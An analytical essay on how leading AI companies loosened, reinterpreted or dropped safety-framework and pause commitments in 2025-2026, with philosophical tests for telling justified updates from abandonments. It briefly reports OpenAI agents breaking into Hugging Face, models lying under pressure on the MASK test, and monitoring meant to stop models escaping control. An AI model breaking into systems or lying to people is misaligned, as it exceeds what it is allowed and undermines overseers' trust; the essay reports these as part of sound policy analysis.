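On November 10, 2026, in an amended filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. Five days earlier, METR, which had access to internal data, had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

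The old policy had a comparable threshold, AI R&D-5. Anthropic would reach this threshold if it observed or projected that the effective compute of the world's most capable model would grow as much in one year as it had in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic put the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years of growth is 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold.

By July, Anthropic had replaced this fixed figure in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The threshold now applies if Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would see without much help from AI, as long as automation is a plausible cause and further acceleration seems likely. It also applies if models could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. In Anthropic's illustration, ordinary progress is 9-fold a year, so double the rate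 means two years' progress in one, or 81-fold. This is far below the old figure of 1,000-fold, although the two figures don't measure quite the same improvements. Anthropic could therefore have met the new threshold in November without meeting the old one.

It would very probably have reached AI R&D-4, the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job, because Anthropic was already struggling to rule that out in February. But AI R&D-4 required only the security Anthropic already had and a written case about its models' goals. Anthropic would have faced a much harder choice under the old policy only if AI R&D-5 also applied. The table compares the old policy in that situation with the new one, assuming the July version was still in force in November.

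| | Version 2.2, at AI R&D-5 | Version 3.4, at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Security | At least enough to stop theft by states | Ambitious research projects on security, plus thorough logging of AI development |
| Case for safety | Anthropic expected to have to show that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Risk Reports with outside review; a strong argument is only a recommendation for the industry |
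| If the safeguards aren't ready | No training or deployment, unless Anthropic used the competitor clause | No general duty to stop |

Anthropic almost certainly lacked security that could stop states, given what Karnofsky had written nine months before. If AI R&D-5 applied, Anthropic would have had to stop, use the competitor clause or amend the policy. It might have had some time, because the forecast it had announced was about future models, and the old policy required the safeguards before Anthropic trained or deployed a model that reached the threshold. The new policy requires Anthropic to delay in two cases, but neither seems to have applied. Anthropic didn't have a clear lead, since OpenAI had claimed in September to have overtaken it, and there was no strong evidence that all its competitors could show their most capable models to be safe. For other cases, Anthropic wrote only that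 it "would strongly consider pausing".

Even under the old policy, Anthropic might well have continued instead of pausing. It could have argued that OpenAI was about to reach the same threshold without adequate security. But it would have had to lower its own safeguards openly, acknowledge the overall danger and lobby for regulation. Under the new policy, it can continue without any such announcement and explain its decision in its next Risk Report.

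Karnofsky had predicted that Anthropic would be more candid about its models once candor no longer obliged it to stop, and the November announcement fits. Other pressures can also explain the announcement. METR had just published its estimate, and a company that misleads investors in a securities filing can face legal penalties. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. In METR's November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

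## Safety frameworks at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause and published its reasons. Other developers have loosened their safety frameworks with less attention, sometimes without changing the text. A company can keep a framework in force for years while applying it less strictly.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, mounting cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A High model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI won't deploy such a model until its safeguards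 "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, and the framework requires safeguards even while OpenAI is developing it.

The 2025 version has a competitor clause. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system "without instituting comparable safeguards", OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must first rigorously confirm that the other developer has done this. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

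These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's were in October 2024. Anthropic could lower its safeguards when a rival was only about to pass a threshold, and it didn't promise to stay more protective than that rival. But OpenAI's promise to stay more protective requires little if the rival is careless enough. If protection could be scored from 0 to 10 and a rival released a dangerous model at 2, OpenAI could drop from 8 to 3 and still keep its promise. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI assesses that itself.

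Competitors can also affect OpenAI's safeguards in a less noticeable way. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, decides whether safeguards are sufficient before it recommends a release. It considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including the safeguards that other companies use. A careless competitor could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI invoking the clause, and so without any public acknowledgment. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the group's advice.

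OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in the same revision. According to Fortune (2025), it changed testing for the ability to spread disinformation and undermine democracy from mandatory to voluntary. OpenAI argued that persuasion doesn't meet its definition of severe harm and that its usage rules already cover political manipulation. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the first version had defined Critical persuasion as the power to make "almost anyone" act on a belief, which seems severe enough to qualify. A response from OpenAI's own o3 model described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing". Google DeepMind has since added manipulation to its framework.

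OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of topics for further research, explaining that it can't fully study them without classified information. It dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which it said had played no practical role.

The revision loosened some restraints but gave much more space to misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, including when only OpenAI's staff use the model. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, called the new version "clearly better" but thought it "isn't much of a commitment", since OpenAI didn't say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

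### What "halt" turned out to mean

The framework's language is strictest for Critical models. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI first had to apply this part of its framework in August 2026, when it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused only the Astra activities that didn't yet meet its new, stricter security controls. Read literally, the framework seems to require stopping everything until the required standard exists. OpenAI could reply that it hadn't yet found Astra to be Critical, and that it already had the new controls to apply. Both replies are reasonable, but the second also shows how short a halt can be, since the company ends it by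 specifying a standard it considers good enough.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It was still promising to do so eleven days after the Astra announcement, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the framework no longer fit the systems it was building.

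OpenAI's spending on monitoring is better evidence of its sincerity than the wording. It estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. This is an installment cost, one that continues for as long as the monitoring does, and it is large for a company short of chips. But after the Hugging Face break-in, even an insincere company would have paid for some extra monitoring, though perhaps less.

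### Pausing at Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, said that if a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause deployment or development, or add other protocols, such as more precise tests. This was weaker than Anthropic's promise because it offered an alternative to pausing. The second version came out in February 2025, on the day Google deleted its weapons ban. It added that Google's adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

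Unlike OpenAI, Google didn't list conditions it would have to meet before relying on competitors' behavior. Google DeepMind's latest *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes itself as "a set of protocols that aims to address severe risks". The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers it an improvement overall, partly because its security standard is stricter, but finds the new governance section thin and notes that Google still relies on its own judgment.

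In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached the "critical" level of risk. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that Meta had since retreated from its commitment to pause, that Google had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and that OpenAI had weakened its own through the competitor clause.

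| Company | Earlier position | Reviewers' criticism in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No further development while a model's risk stayed critical despite safeguards | Requirements can change with competitors' behavior, and leaders can override the advisory group |
| Google DeepMind | Hold deployment or development, or add other protocols | Pause commitments effectively voided, and no clear authority over safety decisions |
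| Meta | Stop developing models at critical risk | Backsliding on pausing, a narrower range of risks and undisclosed thresholds |
| xAI | No deployment of models that lie too often on a test | Thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure links them to deployment |

According to one of the index's reviewers, none of the developers has to apply its framework strictly if its competitors don't do something similar. This is a fair description of the three companies that tie their safeguards to those of rivals, but it overlooks a difference in what they must disclose. OpenAI must announce any use of its clause, so outsiders could hold it to account afterward. A company that says only that its safeguards may depend on the rest of the industry can loosen them without telling anyone that the condition has been met.

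### OpenAI's coding model

The Midas Project, an advocacy group, tracks whether AI companies change or break their safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's complaints against OpenAI, Google and xAI. In each case, the company released a model that seemed to fall under a rule it had in force at the time.

The OpenAI dispute is about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called it the company's first model to hit "high" for cybersecurity. In the model's safety report, OpenAI said it didn't have definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold but was treating it as High and "activating the associated safeguards".

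OpenAI's framework requires such a model to have strong security, protection against misuse before public release, and protection against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had skipped the protection against misalignment and so broken a California law that requires companies to follow their published frameworks. Gallagher points out that OpenAI acknowledged, on page 29 of its safety report, that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard.

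OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the group had misinterpreted the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said a High cyber rating triggers the safeguards against misalignment only "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

The phrase OpenAI relies on appears in the framework's column describing the risk, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could escape its controls and make every other risk harder to manage. The column listing the required safeguards contains no such condition. OpenAI's reading partly fits the rule's purpose, because a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to escape. But the text better supports the Midas Project's reading, and both Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

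OpenAI's interpretation is also hard to apply in practice, because the company says it has no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so nobody could tell when the requirement applied. In this launch, OpenAI accepted the High rating despite doubt about whether the model warranted it, but gave itself the benefit of the doubt on whether the requirement applied. Accepting the rating was easier because OpenAI's interpretation had reduced what the rating required.

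That July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had put its safeguards against misalignment in place. OpenAI acknowledged in August that it hadn't monitored every training run and test in which models used tools. It hadn't monitored the model responsible for the break-in because, Constantin reports, it had underestimated the model's abilities.

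The incident makes OpenAI's narrow reading look imprudent, because a safeguard that applies only after a company has recognized a model's autonomy offers little protection against models whose abilities the company has underestimated. It doesn't settle the February dispute, since a hacking test is not necessarily large-scale internal use.

A framework also depends on the people who apply it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

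### Google's Deep Think update

On February 12, 2026, Google released an improved version of Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini 3 model spends longer on hard problems. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think. In its safety framework, Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

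The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the upgraded Deep Think. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had also run further safety tests and that these showed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, a document describing a model's abilities and test results. *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms* (Swagath, 2026) described the upgraded Deep Think as the new model's technical foundation.

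Gallagher infers that the public had spent seven days using an unannounced model while Google pointed to the previous model's evaluation. That seems likely, though part of the jump in scores could come from comparing a slow, expensive mode with an ordinary one. Google had promised in its framework to evaluate any material increase in performance, whether or not the underlying model was new. Its first answer would therefore not have excused it even if true.

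Google's second answer is a better defense. If the company did carry out more evaluations, it may have kept its promise, and the complaint is then mostly about publication. But outsiders have only Google's word for this, which it gave only after a follow-up question.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish a safety framework. Its first draft, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version followed in August, six months late. But this version contained something that its rivals' frameworks mostly lack, a number that anyone could check. xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test that pressures models to say things they otherwise treat as false.

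One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a MASK score of 71.9%. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The argument has some merit, since a programmer fixing a bug may never put the model under the kind of pressure that MASK applies. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts as an agent, as coding models do. If xAI had wanted an exception for coding models, it could have written one a week earlier, when it must have been close to releasing Grok Code Fast 1.

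A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. xAI may have trained it until it passed, which is what the rule was meant to achieve, or the result may be luck. Either way, the rule allows a model that lies under pressure nearly half the time, so keeping the rule would have been only weak evidence of caution.

xAI has the least developed framework of the four companies and the clearest apparent violation. That is partly because it wrote down a number. OpenAI and Google could argue about what "in conjunction with" or "material" meant, and a company that learns from these disputes may conclude that numbers are dangerous to publish.

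### Why reinterpretation is hard to catch

The text of OpenAI's framework hadn't changed, so comparing versions would not have exposed the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Someone had to notice that a rating in one document triggered a requirement in another, then search a long safety report for signs that the company had met it. OpenAI itself published the decisive passage, on page 29. Without it, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence, so the cases that become public probably come disproportionately from companies that disclose a lot.

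A sincere company with a good reason to loosen a rule also has less to fear from changing it openly. In the earlier example, a reversal lowers an observer's belief in a company's sincerity from 67% to 53%. If sincere companies loosen a rule openly 80% of the time and reinterpret it otherwise, while insincere ones revise openly only 40% of the time (these figures are also invented), belief is 69% after an open revision and 27% after a reinterpretation. The open revision leaves belief slightly above the original 67% because the company's candor makes up for the reversal.

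The difference may be smaller than it appears. Companies write these rules before they know what their models will be like, so even an honest company sometimes has to decide how an old rule applies to a new case. An observer should first ask whether the company's reading is the natural one. If it is, the company has only applied its rule. OpenAI's reading wasn't the natural one, but the company disclosed it in the safety report, which is less damaging than reinterpreting the rule silently.

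Undetected reinterpretation also casts some doubt on companies that follow their rules strictly, which they could remove by publishing enough for outsiders to check.

### Two scorecards

The Future of Life Institute's latest index, published in July 2026, compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and the harm a company's products already cause. Staff collected public evidence up to June 3 and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, choosing how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

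Anthropic got the highest grade in the index, a C+, and Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI failed. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost".

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025) covers a different set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden administration, including testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of the items and settled the rest by discussion.

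The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft led with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, was last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero.

| Company | Overall index grade, 2026 | Grade for safety framework | White House commitments met, by end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | 83% |
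| OpenAI | C | C+ | 83% |
| Google (DeepMind in the index) | C | C | 80% |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 67% |
| xAI | F | D | Did not sign |

The studies addressed different questions but produced similar rankings. However, Anthropic got the best grade for its framework four months after removing the promise that had made the framework distinctive. The reviewers graded the framework's quality, and a detailed policy that promises less can still be better than a vague one. The grade doesn't measure whether Anthropic is likely to keep its next promise.

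### What grades reveal about motive

Both scorecards rely largely on what companies publish. Wang and colleagues point out that, apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to disclose how they were complying. A zero for protecting model weights could therefore mean that a company has poor security, keeps good security secret, or has few models to steal. The last is possible because the signatories included firms that mostly don't build models.

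High scores can also mislead. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that don't make image or audio models got full marks automatically. All sixteen got credit for reporting what their models can do, but this is no evidence of motive, because even an insincere company would advertise its models' abilities. The study also couldn't show whether any company had changed its behavior because of its commitments.

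A scorecard would measure sincerity better if it gave most weight to practices that cost money and win little praise, such as slowing research to improve security. These practices are also the hardest for outsiders to see. The Future of Life Institute, for example, looked at how companies assess cybersecurity risks because companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalizes companies that publish model weights and let customers add their own controls. A panel less worried about catastrophe might have given higher grades and cared less about pausing. It would presumably still have found that the companies loosened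 their pledges, because that finding depends on comparing texts.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies and that their participation "shows that they care". It shows at least that they care about their grades. If companies improve their practices to get better grades, the public may be safer, but the grades become weaker evidence of sincerity. Similarly, schooling in Spence's model becomes weaker evidence of ability once less able workers also find it worthwhile.

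xAI declined to answer the survey for the first time this year. By the same reasoning as for companies that keep a restraint, anyone who gives the others some credit for answering should trust xAI slightly less for its silence.

### Did one retreat make the next easier?

One of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The dates only partly support this. Google made its safeguards depend on other developers a year before Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, and OpenAI added its competitor clause ten months before. Anthropic could have influenced those changes only through its own competitor clause of October 2024.

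Some evidence suggests that OpenAI borrowed from its competitors. In footnotes to its 2025 framework, it acknowledged that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for choosing risks. So it must have studied a version of Anthropic's policy that contained a competitor clause. But it didn't credit anyone for its own competitor clause, and METR had publicly suggested the idea to all developers in 2023.

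The companies may also have loosened their policies independently, for the same reason. Gallagher cites a July 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". In their view, the investors and computing suppliers who pay for expensive training runs won't tolerate commitments that reduce returns. All the leading developers face that pressure, so they could be expected to loosen their policies at around the same time.

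The companies' separate documents for legal compliance are similarly ambiguous. Anthropic published one that was thinner than its RSP just before California's law took effect. OpenAI published its equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), in May 2026, alongside a Preparedness Framework that includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI may have learned from Anthropic that it could keep its voluntary promises out of its legal filing, or its lawyers may have reached the same conclusion independently.

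Anthropic's retreat probably reduced the penalty for later ones. While its promise stood, an OpenAI researcher angry about a weakened policy could threaten to leave for a company with a stricter one, and a critic could ask why OpenAI wouldn't match it. Both now have less leverage. This effect is hard to observe, and the first major revision after Anthropic's, which Google published in April 2026, doesn't show it clearly. Google issued no press release and only added an update date to the post that had announced the previous version (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), but the new version seems to have strengthened the framework on balance.

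By the middle of 2026, the leading companies had moved toward a common position on pausing. The Future of Life Institute reports that, within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. All three made their support conditional on well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, so if one large developer refused, the others would be free to continue.

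## Telling a justified update from an abandonment

When a company drops a restraint, it usually presents the change as a justified update, meaning that new information showed the restraint no longer served its purpose. Critics usually see an abandonment, meaning that the restraint had become burdensome although the reason for it remained. The two can look much the same from outside. Philosophers face a similar problem with people who go back on resolutions and promises, and their work suggests what evidence to look for.

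### Resolutions and promises

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention that people form partly to defeat desires they expect to have later. He thinks weakness of will is unreasonably revising a resolution because of those desires. He rejects the traditional definition, on which weak-willed people knowingly act against their own judgment of what is best. He imagines a man who accepts every argument for giving up meat but freely admits that he has no intention of doing so. The man is inconsistent, but most people would save the word "weak-willed" for someone who keeps vowing to give up meat and keeps eating it.

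Many corporate restraints are resolutions in this sense. A company has little reason to ban weapons work unless it expects to be offered some, or to promise a pause unless it expects to want to continue someday. If it then ends the ban to win a contract, it has given in to the temptation it adopted the ban to resist.

Holton allows for exceptions. A person might resolve to go without water for two days, just to see how it feels, and find after one day that the thirst is far worse than expected. Persisting would then be stubborn. Someone might also drop a resolution after becoming convinced that it rested on a false premise. Holton doesn't count this as weakness of will, even if the new conviction is unreasonable, unless the conviction is itself a rationalization that the desire produced. Companies that reverse a restraint nearly always claim this exception. (*What in the world is weakness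 of will?* reports experiments suggesting that people use the term more loosely than Holton does, but his pattern is worth looking for in a company whatever people call it.)

A resolution concerns only the person who makes it, while a promise gives someone else a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes Thomas Hobbes's argument that nobody can be bound to himself, because "he that can bind, can release". A promise to another person binds because only that person can release the promisor. In T. M. Scanlon's modern version, someone who deliberately gives another person an assurance they want must do as he said, unless they release him or he has a special justification.

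Nobody can easily release an AI company from a restraint, because the restraint is an assurance to employees, investors, legislators and the public. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick considered promises to people who have died or can't be reached. If circumstances have changed a lot, most people would try to do what the person they promised would have wanted, but Sidgwick thought this made the obligation very vague. A company that says its supporters would surely approve of a change is making the same kind of guess, even though it could ask them.

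The essay *Promises, Commitments, and the Nature of Obligation* argues that a person can make a "commitment", which creates a real obligation to someone else but leaves her the power to release herself. AI companies often use the word, and this meaning would suit them. But people deciding whether to rely on a company's commitment need to know beforehand that the company can release itself.

### When circumstances change

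Some people hold that every promise includes an unspoken condition that circumstances stay roughly the same. Sidgwick objected that such a condition makes the duty much less definite. Governments tried to make it more definite in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose text FCDO (1980), Britain's foreign ministry, has published. Under Article 62, a state may withdraw from a treaty because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if all of these conditions hold:

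- The parties did not foresee the change.
- The earlier circumstances were "an essential basis of the consent of the parties to be bound".
- The change radically transforms the extent of what the state still has to do.

A state can't use a fundamental change of circumstances as an excuse to leave a treaty if it caused the change by breaching an obligation to the other parties. The Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62* describes the rule as applying only in exceptional circumstances, and Argentina refused to accept it at all.

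Hungary tried to rely on the rule in a dispute over a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It cited political upheaval, the project's falling economic value, better environmental knowledge and new legal norms. According to *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia), Judgment* (Bekker, 1998), the International Court of Justice found that these developments had not been completely unforeseen in 1977 and that the earlier circumstances had not been an essential basis of the agreement.

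Hungary's reasons resemble those of AI companies, which also say that politics turned against them, costs rose and the science developed. No court applies Article 62 to a corporate policy, but it is a reasonable place to start because it is a compromise between governments that wanted to hold others to their word and keep a way out for themselves.

### Why the company changed its mind

A company's reason for changing a restraint is a poor excuse if the company foresaw that reason when it adopted the restraint. Hobbes similarly argued that something that didn't stop a man from making an agreement shouldn't excuse him from keeping it. Anthropic, for instance, considered one such excuse in 2023 and rejected it, writing that danger from other companies' models would not make danger from its own acceptable.

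A company that writes down what could go wrong seems more likely to fail this test than one that never thought about it. But it can write an exception for a problem it foresees, and using that exception later isn't a reversal. It can't reasonably mention the problem, promise to hold firm anyway, and later treat the problem as news. A company also can't pass just by keeping poor records, because outsiders can check what other people were saying at the time.

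The more important question is whether the company has learned that the restraint no longer serves its purpose, or whether the restraint has only become more expensive. Suppose a company delays an image generator until it can mark the images invisibly, and researchers then show that anyone can erase the marks in seconds. Waiting for the marks no longer protects anybody. If instead a customer offers twice as much for early access, the delay costs the company more but protects people as well as it did before.

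A puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka shows why the purpose of a restraint matters. Someone offers you a fortune if you sincerely intend tonight to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day. You will be paid before you have to drink it, so by tomorrow you will have no reason to. A company that adopts a restraint only to win trust likewise has no reason to keep it once it has the trust. A sincere company still has the purpose it adopted the restraint for, so it needs a reason to stop.

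Sidgwick's view of promises suggests that new information excuses companies less than they suppose. He thought that someone who promises to use a particular means is not normally released just because he comes to doubt that it will work. So a company that drops a restraint may wrong the people who relied on it, even if the company has good evidence that the restraint has stopped working. But the company's motives can still be sound, and an observer is trying to judge those motives.

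Cost may sometimes be a good reason to drop a restraint. Sidgwick wrote that a foolish promise still binds, but that many conscientious people would break one if the sacrifice were extremely disproportionate to the good it did. Few would expect a company to go bankrupt over a minor restraint. Dropping the restraint to avoid bankruptcy would be excusable, but it would still be an abandonment, and observers would learn roughly how much the company was willing to give up to keep it.

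### How the company made the change

Under Article 65 of the Vienna Convention, a state that wants to leave a treaty must tell the other parties what it proposes and why, and normally wait at least three months for objections. Observers can similarly ask whether a company announced its change openly and before the restraint applied. Mowshowitz preferred Anthropic's early notice to a silent breach, and thinks it differs most from a company quietly rewriting its policy just before a release.

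Early notice is weak evidence that a company still cares about a restraint's purpose, because a company that never wants to face a test would also drop the restraint before the test begins. It is better evidence of honesty, and it gives people who relied on the restraint time to respond. Even the month that OpenAI gave before its November 2026 usage policies took effect is rather short for that.

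It also matters whether the company followed revision terms it had set in advance. Holton distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from revising it. In his view, a resolution is mainly a reason not to reopen the question when tempted. Once people reopen it, the resolution is only one consideration among many and may well be outweighed. So it matters whether a company reviews its rules because a review is scheduled every spring or because a customer has complained, since in the second case it is already under pressure.

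*Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) raises a difficulty for this approach. In his later work, Holton describes a resolution as two intentions, one to do something and another not to be deflected from it. The paper objects that temptation can undermine the second as easily as the first. Similarly, a company that can rewrite its policy can usually rewrite the terms for revising it.

That is a good reason to give little credit for terms that a company controls alone. Terms deserve more credit if an outsider has to agree to any change, or if they specify what evidence would justify one. A company that has such terms and ignores them is also harder to excuse. When Hungary argued that the 1977 treaty had become impossible to perform, the court pointed out that the treaty already provided ways to adjust the project. Anthropic likewise had a competitor clause for the situation it feared, but chose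 to drop its promise instead of using the clause.

### What the company did next

If a restraint cost a company $100 million and did little good, the company could drop it and spend some of the savings on something that served the restraint's purpose better, if it still cared about that purpose. So observers can ask whether the company replaced the restraint with anything of similar cost.

Karnofsky would probably object to measuring cost. He wants safety policies to reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain", so an expensive rule is no better than a cheap one that works equally well. This is right but incomplete. A company shouldn't have to waste money, but if it replaces an expensive rule with a cheaper one, it should be able to show that the new rule serves the original purpose as well as the old one did. If its costs fall by 90% and it can't show this, it probably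 made the change to save money. The company doesn't need to show this if the original purpose has lapsed, because the old rule then needs no replacement.

A single change is hard to interpret, so it helps to check whether a company ever tightens its restraints to its own disadvantage. Companies write these rules without knowing much about what their future models will do. If the rules are honest guesses, some should turn out too strict and others too lenient. If each of five revisions were as likely to tighten as to loosen, the chance of all five loosening would be 1 in 32. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had always thought Anthropic's policy was empty, asking people to "not always be surprised in the same direction".

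Comparing how often companies loosen and tighten their rules is unfair to a company whose first rules were very strict, because it had more room to loosen them than to tighten them. Most restraints also cost more as the market grows, which pushes every company toward loosening. Observers therefore shouldn't expect a company to tighten its rules as often as it loosens them. But models have become far more capable since 2023, and a company that has never found one of its rules too weak for them probably hasn't checked whether its rules are still adequate.

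### The six cases compared

The table applies these tests to one change from each case. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms kept a restraint, so for that case the table covers the earlier change that left only two limits. For the safety frameworks, it covers OpenAI's competitor clause. "Passes" means the answer supports calling the change a justified update.

| Change | Reason not foreseen | New information about purpose | Open, early notice | Followed set terms | Similar cost in its place | Ever tightens at own expense |
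|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases Claude, March 2023 | Unclear: no public reason from 2022 | Passes: a race had begun | Fails: explained only in the month of release | Unclear: no published terms | Unclear: a disputed assurance to stay behind the frontier | Passes: later held back Mythos |
| Google deletes its weapons and surveillance ban, February 2025 | Fails: China's ambitions were public in 2017 | Mixed: supports only a narrower ban | Mixed: new text public, deletion not mentioned | Unclear: had said only that it would adapt | Fails: nothing specific on either use | Unclear: dropped a drone bid, but changed no rule |
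| OpenAI deletes "military and warfare", January 2024 | Unclear: no known record of the drafting | Mixed: supports an exception for cyber defense | Fails: a journalist found the change | Unclear: no known terms | Mostly fails: a slightly wider weapons ban | Mixed: stricter surveillance terms in 2026, after a backlash |
| Anthropic narrows its military limits, 2024 to January 2026 | Unclear: few public reasons | Unclear: few public reasons | Mixed: announced in 2024, later mostly in contracts | Unclear: no known terms | Unclear: no known replacement | Passes: cut off customers linked to China's ruling party |
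| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Mostly fails: foresaw rivalry, though perhaps not ambiguous tests | Mixed: a lone pause may achieve less, but also costs more | Passes: acted before it had to pause | Mixed: followed the amendment procedure, not the competitor clause | Mixed: new reports and goals, far cheaper than a pause | Mixed: more outside review, no stronger duty to stop |
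| OpenAI adds a competitor clause, April 2025 | Fails: METR had described the problem in 2023 | Unclear: no known new evidence | Passes: published before any use | Unclear: no known terms | Mixed: more attention to misalignment | Mixed: costly monitoring in 2026, after a break-in |

Google's and OpenAI's reversals of their military bans look most like abandonments. Each company had a respectable reason for a narrow exception but made a much larger change. Claude's release comes closest to a justified update, because a rival had already started the race that Anthropic hoped to avoid. However, Anthropic published so little at the time that its account is hard to check.

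Many of the unclear answers concern Anthropic's military limits, which it loosened mostly in private contracts. Observers shouldn't count these answers as failures, but they shouldn't give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt either, since a company has considerable control over which of its reasons become public.

The most important test is whether the company learned something new about the restraint's purpose, so it would be a mistake to just count the tests a company passes. Giving prompt notice of a change made purely for money is decent, but the change is still an abandonment. The other tests mainly help when the company's own account of what it learned is hard to believe.

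### Restraints that were mistakes from the start

Sometimes a company revises a rule only because it has changed its mind about the rule. Habryka, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, called its old policy obviously unworkable, and Karnofsky described the revision mainly as a correction of design flaws. If they are right, Anthropic can't attribute the revision to new circumstances, but it would also be silly to keep a bad rule forever.

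Sidgwick discussed a promise that the promisor comes to see as harmful to the person he made it to, though circumstances haven't changed. Nobody should hand over poison because he promised to. In less extreme cases, Sidgwick could find no clear point at which the promisor should stop deferring to the other person's judgment. He concluded that people don't clearly agree that a promise is binding unless a long list of conditions holds, including that the promisor understands how the other person took it.

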